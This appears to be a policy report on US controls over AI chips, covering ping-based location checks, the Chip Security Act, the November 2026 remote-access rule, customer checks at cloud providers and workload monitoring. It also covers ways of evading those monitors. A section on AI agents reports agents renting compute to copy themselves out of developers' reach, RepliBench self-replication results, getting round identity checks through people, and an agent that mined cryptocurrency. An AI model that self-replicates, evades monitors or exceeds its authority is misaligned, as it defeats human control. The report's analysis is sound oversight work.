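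If even a tenth of the 450,000 chips ended up in one place and each was as fast as an H100, their owner could repeat GPT-5's training in about six weeks. The chips would be less useful if they were split among buyers who each had only a few hundred.

### Locating a chip by timing its answer

BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, tips and companies' own disclosures, and it visits some buyers. These methods catch smugglers, but they rarely show where a particular chip is today. Location verification would let BIS get this information from the chip itself.

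Ping-based location verification needs a chip with a secret key that it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The check works as follows:

1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. A valid one means that this chip's key produced the answer, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance.
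4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid answer from a chip after 3 milliseconds. The signal took at most 1.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, and a round trip through fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds, so the chip can't be there. Even if its owner had a radio link that carried signals at the full speed of light, the limit would be 450 kilometres.

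The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables bend, routers cause delays and signing takes time. If the chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign, the limit grows by 1,000 kilometres unless the server can subtract the shortest possible signing time.

A slow answer alone doesn't show where a chip is. An answer after 40 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one in Singapore on a congested connection. The server could repeat the test at a quieter hour, or another landmark could run it. If no landmark ever gets a fast answer, BIS has a reason to send someone to check.

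A chip's owner can delay its signal but cannot make it travel faster than light. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Singapore, a smuggler would have to copy its secret key to a computer in Singapore or break the signing process in some other way. IAPS's 2024 paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* also warns about dark fibre, private cable without the delays of the public internet. Dark fibre could fool a system that estimates distance from typical internet speeds. It would not affect the Singapore calculation, which already assumes the fastest possible fibre connection.

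The smuggler's simplest option is to keep the chip off the internet, so that it still works but never responds to checks. A missed response gives investigators a lead, but repairs and network faults can also cause one. If BIS monitored a million lawfully placed chips and 1% failed to respond in a given week, investigators would have 10,000 false leads. They would do better to look for a whole shipment that has stopped responding than to chase single chips.

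### Pinging compared with inspection

In *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed whether these methods are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only pinging and physical inspection met all four criteria. The table combines their findings with accuracy figures from IAPS.

| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Main weakness |
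|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks the chips | The exact rack | Expensive; shows only where the chips were that day |
| Video inspection | The operator films the racks for an auditor | The exact rack, if the film is genuine | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| GPS | The device works out its position from satellites | 3–100 m | About $200 of equipment can fake the signal, which is also weak indoors |
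| Network-based methods | The device reports nearby phone masts, wifi or network addresses | 50–500 m in cities | Relies on public systems that are easy to manipulate |
| Pinging | Landmark servers time the chip's signed answers | 10–1,000 km | Cannot identify the building; needs landmarks nearby and a secure key |

The CSET team compared costs by simulating more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Pinging found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspection in every scenario. It also scales better, since a landmark can check thousands of chips without anyone travelling. However, the simulations can't show how well smugglers would adapt, and inspectors must still visit the building to find out whether a chip that doesn't respond is broken, badly connected or gone.

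CSET describes the cost of pinging as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS was more optimistic in 2024 and expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer reports a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million a year is small beside the $160 million of chips in the Texas case, but BIS would also need to pay people to follow up the leads.

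CSET recommends letting companies choose a method at first. After a test period, BIS could require whichever methods worked best or keep the choice open. A single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, and report any that are missing. Otherwise the duty to report might rest with a shell company that no longer exists. CSET proposes that an independent operator certified by BIS run the landmark servers, because a chip designer would have a conflict of interest.

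This design needs an up-to-date record of who owns each chip. CNAS (2025) proposed building one by requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or sell a controlled chip. BIS could impose this requirement under its existing powers.

CSET also argues that the debate has given too little attention to the shortcomings of location verification. Its best accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so it cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. In the example above, the 300-kilometre circle around Singapore includes southern Malaysia and part of Indonesia. A circle that size is good enough to exclude China but not to enforce a licence that names one site. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out that pinging also gives little information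 while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. The first sign of diversion may be that a chip due in Malaysia never starts responding to pings.

By the time location verification shows that a chip has been diverted, the chip may be in China, where American inspectors cannot seize it. Location verification is therefore more useful for preventing future smuggling than for recovering smuggled chips. It can show which distributor's chips keep disappearing, so that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can cut off that distributor's supply.

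### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a version in the House. The bill covers the chips and computers under export-control entries 3A090 and 4A090. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill would have required security mechanisms before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

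The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central provision, which would require the Commerce Department to make exported chips have a mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would have a year from enactment to impose this requirement, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. It could choose the mechanism, and the options include pinging and periodic audits at the buyer's site.

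One of the objections in Rehman's post is sound, though Rehman acknowledges having no legal training. An operator may know about a "periodic" audit weeks ahead, which gives it time to hide evidence. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations without waiting for Congress.

The Chip Security Act is now part of the annual US defence bill for 2027. The House passed its version in July 2026, and on 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text negotiated between the two chambers. That text includes the act and two other export measures, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The package would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House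 official cited in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). The House could vote within days of the release. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures have a good chance of becoming law, but they were not yet law when the text was released.

#### Can companies do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, recalled that Nvidia's representatives privately said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The representatives never put this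 in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request to confirm Foster's account.

Other evidence supports Foster. Researchers have demonstrated ping-based location verification on H100s, using ordinary rented cloud servers as landmarks. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and signal delay to assess a chip's location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

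This makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible, but the announcement gave no start date and did not specify which chips the requirement covers. The tool helps customers verify their own chips for BIS audits, which is a weaker arrangement than CSET's independent operator. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia supports signed self-reporting only on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. That would leave out the H100s and H200s in the Texas case, although the H100 demonstration suggests that the older hardware can support self-reporting too.

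Industry critics also said that 180 days was too short, because major chip redesigns take two or three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replied that Nvidia's processors already contain the necessary key, so most of the changes would be to software. IAPS thought the work could take as little as six months, half the one-year deadline in the March text.

#### Is it secure, and will customers accept it?

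Nvidia has argued against putting backdoors or "kill switches" in chips because an attacker might learn to use them. Chinese authorities have raised similar concerns about the company's products. Supporters of the bill answer that checking a chip's approximate location with a ping requires neither. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the software would confirm only the chip's approximate region and would not reveal its data or computations. It argues that companies such as Nvidia already collect more invasive operating data from customers.

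That is a fair description of pinging, but customers also have to consider what could be required later. IAPS's own 2024 paper discusses "region locking", in which a chip would slow down or stop if nobody could verify its location. The Chip Security Act does not require this, but a foreign government might worry that a future Congress would once tracking was in place. Lawmakers could reduce that worry by explicitly ruling out remote shutdown.

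The industry fears that buyers will turn to Huawei or another Chinese supplier to avoid American tracking. That would be difficult for now. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund estimates that Huawei makes only 200,000 AI chips a year, while estimated Chinese demand for Nvidia's H20 alone is 1.8 million. The industry's argument will become stronger as Chinese production grows. But American authorities already hide trackers in some shipments, and an open system with published limits may damage trust less than a secret one.

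Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace raised a more basic problem in Transformer's article, which is that tracking makes sense only if the US government wants to keep the chips out of China. Every H200 it licenses for sale there reduces demand for smuggled ones, but also weakens the reason to look for them. A ban on Blackwell sales would give location verification a clearer purpose.

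### What a chip's location cannot show

A chip can be where its licence requires while a barred company uses it from another country. The Institute for Security and Technology calls remote access through the cloud "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. Pinging cannot detect this, because the landmark in Singapore receives the same signed answer whether the customer is a local hospital or a Chinese military laboratory. A separate US rule from November 2026 addresses remote access.

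The answer also contains nothing about the job that the chip is running.

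## Checking who rents computing power

### Why renting escaped the export rules

US export law applies to things that cross a border, such as chips, servers and copies of software. When a company rents a chip, only data crosses the border. BIS advised in 2009 that its export rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

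Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account that gave it access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. The university bought this access through a Chinese intermediary. Selling the university either chip would have required a US licence, but renting them to it did not.

The amount was small. At $2 an hour, $28,000 buys 14,000 hours on an H100, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, and prices in 2024 were higher. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than a hundred times as much computing power. The case mattered because export law would not have stopped a much larger order.

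Renting out computing power also gives a government more control than selling chips. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that an exporter cannot take back a chip it has sold, while a cloud provider can end a rental at any time and always knows how much the customer is using. They therefore opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers, which they thought would push those customers towards Chinese chips or other countries' clouds, and proposed checking the customers instead.

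### What a customer check involves

A know-your-customer check verifies who a customer is, and who owns or controls it, before a company serves it. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require one for customers above a compute threshold, which they would have set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4. Their proposal amounts to this procedure:

1. Measure the order. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a bill into FLOP without seeing the customer's data. Customers who want thousands of chips usually negotiate with a sales team well in advance. For those who grow gradually, the provider sets warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cuts off anyone who reaches it unchecked.
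2. Identify the company. The provider collects its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and compares them with government registries.
3. Find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. Egan and Heim borrow the US Treasury's definition, which covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. The provider records each owner's birth date, nationality, home address and identity number.
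4. Ask what the computing power is for, and whether the customer will sublet any of it.
5. Look for warning signs. Besides a match on the Entity List or a sanctions list, these include unclear funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and an order far larger than leading models need.
6. Serve, report or refuse. The government defines high-risk profiles, and the provider reports customers who fit them. It turns away those whom the law bars.
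7. Keep records of approvals and refusals, and repeat the check if the customer's use outgrows the project it described.

The threshold in the first step needs to be set carefully. A developer's total compute use can be two to four times that of its final training run, because it also runs experiments. A threshold based on the size of one run will therefore cover some customers whose finished models are smaller than those the regulator meant to cover. It can also miss important customers. DeepSeek-V3's final run used less than a sixth of GPT-4's estimated training compute, so even four times DeepSeek-V3's compute would have been below Egan and Heim's starting point.

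### What carries over from banking

Egan and Heim took most of this from the rules against money laundering. American banks must identify customers and their beneficial owners, check risky customers more closely, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury.

Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, but for over a decade many ignored the requirement. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers also evaded the rule by splitting their deposits into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring, which is now a crime.

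A company can also split its computing to avoid scrutiny, renting a few hundred chips from each of several providers. The providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, but US antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. This method would not catch someone who uses a different shell company at each provider.

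The comparison with banking has limits. A bank sees the amount, sender and recipient of a payment, but a cloud provider mostly sees chip types and hours of use. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Providers therefore have difficulty verifying a customer's stated purpose. Timing also matters more for cloud providers. A frozen bank account still holds the money, but a customer cut off by a cloud provider after four months may already have downloaded the finished model.

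Banks also work within an international system that compute providers lack. The Financial Action Task Force sets common standards and lists countries that fail to apply them, and 166 national intelligence units exchange information. Without a similar system for compute, a customer refused in one country can try a provider in another.

Checking customers would cost compute providers less than it costs banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A check limited to very large compute orders would cover few customers, most of whom have already given the same documents to their bank.

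They relied partly on a US disclosure rule that the Treasury has since weakened. From January 2024, the rule required companies registered in the United States to tell the Treasury who controlled them, which would have made it easier to identify the people behind shell companies. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

### The proposal of January 2024

The Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks in January 2024. The proposal would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, it set no minimum on how much computing power a customer rented, so it would have covered even a foreign student renting one server. Providers would have had to ask every customer whether they were foreign. They would also have had to report foreign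 customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. In June 2026 members of Congress were still proposing a law to require checks at American cloud companies, which would have made little sense if the rule had been in force. The rule has also lost part of its legal basis, because President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that the reporting duty for AI training came from. The identity checks rest on an order against malicious cyber activity that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could still revive them.

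BIS imposed some customer checks through export licences instead. Under terms it published in the Federal Register in January 2026, an exporter seeking a licence to sell advanced chips to China had to show that the recipient would screen remote users. The exporter also had to list any remote users who were located, or had an ultimate parent company, in China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. These terms bind only companies that apply for such a licence.

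### The rule in force since November 2026

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and BIS issued it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but BIS still does not regulate renting as such. Its authority comes from the movement of the chips, so anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip now needs a licence if they know that it will go to a data centre serving certain foreign companies on a large scale.

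The main provisions, as set out in Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and by Morrison Foerster, are these:

- The rule covers service to companies with headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", a list of countries under a US arms embargo that includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. A company based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places.
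- A licence becomes necessary when such customers get access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, equal to about 758 H100s. Indirect access counts.
- Linked data centres count as one. These are sites whose operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- A later change of use counts. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and then begins serving a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence at that point, even if it was not a party to the original export.
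- Building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server does not take it out of the rule, however small its share of the server's value.
- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or posts on social media, are exempt.
- Data centres that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

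BIS will decide applications case by case. It also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In practice this creates a know-your-customer duty, although the rule has no list of documents like Egan and Heim's.

The rule also covers shipments. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. If a government tolerates evasion, the United States may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing.

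In the rule, BIS mostly writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order replaced the older term. The rule covers the same chips and servers as the existing control list, apart from separately listed high-bandwidth memory, so the new name does not limit it to machines cleverer than people.

The rule is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. Commenters could ask BIS to clarify whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to several combined. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". If a data centre rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms, it is over the limit if the two are counted together, but well under it if they are counted separately. Until BIS clarifies this, the cautious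 approach is to add them up.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese-owned customer

Suppose Malaysian investors own a data centre in Johor with 3,000 H100s, which they bought lawfully in 2025. A company registered in Singapore, with a parent in Shenzhen, wants to rent 1,000 of them from January 2027. The operator has six decisions to make.

1. Who owns the chips? If the Singapore company were buying servers and renting only space and electricity, the older licence rule for buyers with a Chinese parent would apply, even to a single chip. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule remained in effect, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Here the operator owns the chips, so the new rule on access applies. The distinction gets blurry if the customer lends the operator the money to buy the chips and then rents all of them.

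2. Who is the ultimate parent? The operator has to follow the shares upwards from Singapore until it reaches Shenzhen. This check fails if the Chinese company has a Singaporean friend hold the shares in his own name. The documents then show a local business with a local owner. The operator might still notice that the supposed owner has no obvious source of money, or that the engineers all log in from China.

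3. Will the customer use the chips itself? A reseller could rent the 1,000 chips and sublet them to the Shenzhen company. The rule covers indirect access, but liability depends on what the operator knows. US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and deliberately not asking is no defence. An operator should therefore make resellers name their customers, forbid further subletting without approval and reserve the right to inspect their records. If the reseller supplies a convincing false list, an honest operator may break no law while the barred company trains its model.

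4. How much computing power is it? A thousand H100s come to 15.8 million TPP, which is over the limit. Seven hundred come to 11.1 million, which is under it. Renting 400 in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Indonesia would not help, because the total is 12.7 million. Renting 700 from each of five unrelated operators might, as each would see an order below the limit. At 40% utilisation those 3,500 chips could match GPT-4's training compute in about six months, or longer if the connections between the sites were slow.

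5. Does the exemption apply? If the customer runs an online shop and uses the chips to recommend products, the operator needs no licence under the access rule. But the same H100s can train a language model, and the operator usually cannot see which job they are running. It can ask for a signed description of the system and compare the pattern of use with it, though neither would prove much.

6. When did the service begin? This rental starts after the rule took effect, so the operator needs a licence before providing access. If it had already served the customer before 19 November, it would have until 17 February to get one.

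If the customer is honest, the operator applies for a licence. If BIS refuses, the operator can offer the customer fewer than 758 chips or turn it away. The operator needs a licence to buy more H100s anyway, since Malaysia is one of the five countries.

Resellers and hidden owners defeat the check at the second and third decisions, so every later decision rests on a false premise. An operator that has failed to identify the Chinese parent has no reason to count chips or consider the exemption. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make their own spot checks, which is feasible while few customers rent on this scale. For example, BIS could compare the names of resellers across its licence files, which no single operator can do.

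### Effects and gaps

The rule quickly affected customers who don't hide who they are. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, AIAIAI.FYI reported. This figure measures lost business rather than lost computing power, because some customers may have found another supplier. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), by the firm's analysts, states that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and that banks had put loans for related projects on hold. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond by training their models at home and running the finished models abroad.

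The same analysts point out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad. When an American seller delivers a chip to Texas, nothing is exported, so the export licence requirement does not apply. Shenzhen University's Amazon account would probably also be lawful today, wherever the servers were. Its whole budget would have covered less than a day's rental of 758 H100s.

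### Letting cloud companies report customers

Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer announced a bill on American data centres in June 2026. It had no title at the time, but appears to be the proposal known as the Cloud Security Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026), it would give cloud companies the means to flag suspicious behaviour and report misuse. Gottheimer emphasised giving companies "the legal clarity they need" to report, while Moolenaar said the bill would require them to verify users' identities. These descriptions are consistent if the identity check is compulsory and reporting to the government is voluntary.

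A company would need permission to report a suspicious customer mainly because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids companies that store or process data for the public to give customer records to the government voluntarily, except in certain cases. They may do so with the customer's consent, in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, or to protect their own rights or property. A suspicion that a customer is secretly training a model for a Chinese company doesn't clearly fit any of these exceptions. The provider may also have promised confidentiality in its contract, and a wrongly reported customer could sue.

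US law protects banks from liability when they report suspicious activity and forbids them to tell the customer. Similar protection for cloud companies would remove a significant obstacle to reporting, but it would not give them a reason to report. A provider that earns a large share of its revenue from one customer might prefer not to investigate that customer closely. If the protection were too broad, a provider could report anyone with a Chinese surname without risking liability. Congress could limit protection to reports that state specific grounds, and restrict what customer data a provider may include.

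### Small offenders and AI agents

Checks on large rentals do very little to stop a man from making fake nude images of a colleague. He can use his own graphics card or rent a chip for an hour, which is far too small an order to trigger a check. The 2024 proposal would also have verified only foreign customers. Even a universal check would probably let him through, since he can give his real name and a valid credit card. It would help police identify him afterward, but it would also require every student and hobbyist who rents a chip to hand over identity documents. Companies that offer finished models can check identities too, and unlike companies that rent out chips, they can see what the user asks for.

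An AI agent might rent computing power for itself to run more copies of itself where its developer cannot switch them off. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in a footnote in 2023 and wanted providers to verify that every customer is a genuine legal entity. An agent has no passport or birth date, so an identity check could be a real obstacle for it.

Early tests supported that idea. *RepliBench* (2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that leading models could already rent machines from cloud providers but struggled to pass know-your-customer checks. Given ten attempts, the best model succeeded more often than not on 15 of 20 groups of tasks related to copying itself. The institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since early 2025, so their difficulty with identity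 checks then is weak evidence about what they can do now.

The size of the order is again a problem, because an agent could rent the few dozen chips it needs for one more copy of itself without coming near 758 H100s or a threshold based on GPT-4. Egan and Heim mention a tiered scheme, with a light check for every customer and a thorough one for the largest, but an order this small would get only the light check. A provider could require a live interview or a payment method tied to a verified person before a customer rents its first AI chip.

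An agent can also avoid the check by persuading or paying a person to open an account, or by using an existing account. The agent at Alibaba that mined cryptocurrency never had to prove its identity, because it ran on servers that its developers already controlled.

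## Monitoring what computing power is used for

In compute monitoring, cloud providers and inspectors observe machines while they run to try to catch problems that checking a customer's identity would miss. For example, an approved customer can train a larger model than it declared, a thief can take over the customer's account, or an AI agent can start jobs that nobody asked for.

### Four roles for cloud providers

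Governments already rely on banks to watch for laundered money. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that cloud providers could do something similar for AI, and give them four roles:

- Securing systems means protecting data centres, networks and customers' models from theft. The authors think that current measures keep out most opportunistic attackers but not hackers working for a state.
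- Keeping records means storing data on who used how much computing power and when. Providers already do this to send out bills, and investigators could use the same records after an incident.
- Verifying activities means checking who the customer is, what kind of job it runs and how large the job is.
- Enforcing rules means slowing, pausing or ending a customer's access.

Verification and enforcement can be handled by different organizations. A provider that finds a suspicious job could let a regulator decide whether to cut it off, and a regulator could order a cut-off based on its own intelligence.

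Providers can close a customer's account today, but they need to see the customer's code or data to block one dangerous model and leave the customer's other work running.

For verification, Heim and colleagues suggest this procedure:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations that are large enough to train a leading model.
2. It records what known jobs look like on that hardware.
3. It uses these records to set simple limits or to train a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
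4. It asks each customer on this hardware to declare the purpose of the job, runs the classifier, and questions the customer if the two disagree.

### What bills, traffic and power reveal

During training, thousands of chips work through a batch of data, exchange their results so that every copy of the model gets the same adjustment, and start again. This can go on for weeks with little need for the internet. A chatbot service handles many separate requests and exchanges data with its users all day.

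| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and the connections between them | Thousands of chips with fast connections suggest a large training run | Hardly |
| Hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Hardly |
| Traffic between servers | Regular exchanges suggest training | Yes, but the job may run less efficiently |
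| Traffic to the internet | Constant exchanges suggest a service with users | Yes |
| Power draw | Steady high power suggests training | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |

The review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training jobs run at or near full power for days to months, while power demand for inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly routines. However, a company that uses a finished model to summarise ten million documents may keep its chips busy day and night without training anything. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time writing answers, so part of a training run looks like inference.

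A provider can estimate the size of a job from the bill, which is easier than determining its type. If a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, the chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP at full speed (10,000 × 989 trillion operations per second × 2.6 million seconds). At 40% utilisation, the total would be 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, right at the EU threshold.

The result is an upper limit on the size of any single training run. The customer may have trained ten smaller models, or none. To narrow down the possibilities, the provider can use counters built into the chips, which record how many instructions each chip has carried out, or measure the traffic between chips.

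Heim and colleagues recommend recording the speed of computation as well as the total amount. A customer could train a model for ten days with one provider, then move the partly trained model to a second and a third. Each provider would see only a third of the total, but could also see that the customer was computing fast enough to cross the threshold within a month. Research on distributed training suggests that a determined developer could also spread one run over many small sites, at extra cost, so that no single provider sees much of it.

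### How accurately a classifier recognises training

In a widely cited result, classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical records of more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubt that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres. In most of this research, the researchers ran the jobs themselves on few types of hardware, so the jobs were more alike than real customers' jobs are.

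Nobody in those experiments was trying to hide anything either. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed deliberate disguise as something researchers had not systematically tested.

Two months later, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) ran 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia processor, from a laptop chip to the B200. The jobs included training, inference, scientific simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second they read nine values that the chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, none of which contains the customer's data. Their classifier separated training from all other jobs, including disguised ones, with 98.2% accuracy.

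They then spent five rounds inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier on them. It caught every disguise of a kind it had seen before. When they left one kind at a time out of the training, it still caught most disguises of the missing kind, but only 43% to 87% of the hardest ones. Those simulated an opponent who had studied the classifier's inner workings, roughly as a developer could after stealing it from the regulator.

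The classifier caught over 99% of the disguised jobs that ran on several chips at once, which is encouraging for monitoring large clusters. But no machine in the study had more than eight chips, and a leading model needs thousands.

The classifier also labelled about 3% of other work as training. If a provider checked 1,000 large jobs, ten of which were undeclared training runs, it would flag about 30 innocent customers along with the ten it was looking for. The provider could manage that many phone calls, but the flags would be a poor basis for cutting customers off automatically.

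### Measuring power when the operator is a suspect

Rahman and Tajdari assume that the chips' readings are genuine. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a tenant. But a data centre owner under suspicion could use software to send the inspector false readings, or to replay old ones from a permitted job. Inspectors would then need chips that protect the readings from tampering, or their own sensors.

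An outside sensor can identify workloads accurately at close range. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The researchers also tested it on training hidden by four disguises it had not been trained on. It detected at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added a rule aimed at that disguise. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would add weeks or months to a long run. However, inspectors would need access to the inside of the servers and could not easily put a probe on every chip in a large data centre.

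A meter on a data centre's power supply could detect large AI training runs. The chips in a large run all do heavy calculation at the same time, then use less power while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In five minutes, the meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

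A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent data centre. The study therefore combined the evidence from a whole day and allowed only about one false alarm per thousand innocent sites. The most effective disguise tested still failed in 87% of runs. In an experiment with a very small model, it also almost doubled the computing power needed to get the same training result.

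These figures come from simulated data centres, and the model of inference was not checked against real measurements. The rhythm that the meter detects also occurs in some inference jobs and non-AI programs. An alarm would justify an inspection but wouldn't prove that anyone had broken a rule.

Power draw is much less useful for estimating how many operations a data centre has performed, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers being processed. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each of which could take between 1 and 1.5 joules. A reading of 150 joules is consistent with 100 operations at 1.5 joules each, but also with 150 operations at 1 joule each, 50 of them undeclared.

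*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much work could be hidden from a power meter. In the worst case, inspectors with only the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule designed to avoid detection hid at least 41%. If inspectors could also rerun the declared work and observe the chips' settings, among other conditions, the limit fell to about 6%. A power meter alone is therefore a useful alarm for undeclared training, but inspectors could not use it to decide whether a run had crossed 10^25 FLOP.

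### A medical chatbot and a fraudulent one

Even a perfect classifier would identify only the type of job. Suppose one company runs an 8-billion-parameter model to explain blood tests, and another runs the same model to defraud pensioners. A 500-token answer takes about 8 × 10^12 FLOP in both cases. The chips perform the same kind of arithmetic, draw about the same power and send out about the same amount of text. The harmful use differs in the content of the text, which these measurements don't capture.

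A few harmful uses might be detectable from the pattern of computing. Someone searching for software vulnerabilities may let a model make thousands of attempts, which could cause a jump in usage. Goemans and colleagues are unsure whether such jumps are rare enough for a provider to notice, since many legitimate customers also let models reason at length. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question whether providers could use the general data they collect to tell that an inference job involves malicious cyberactivity.

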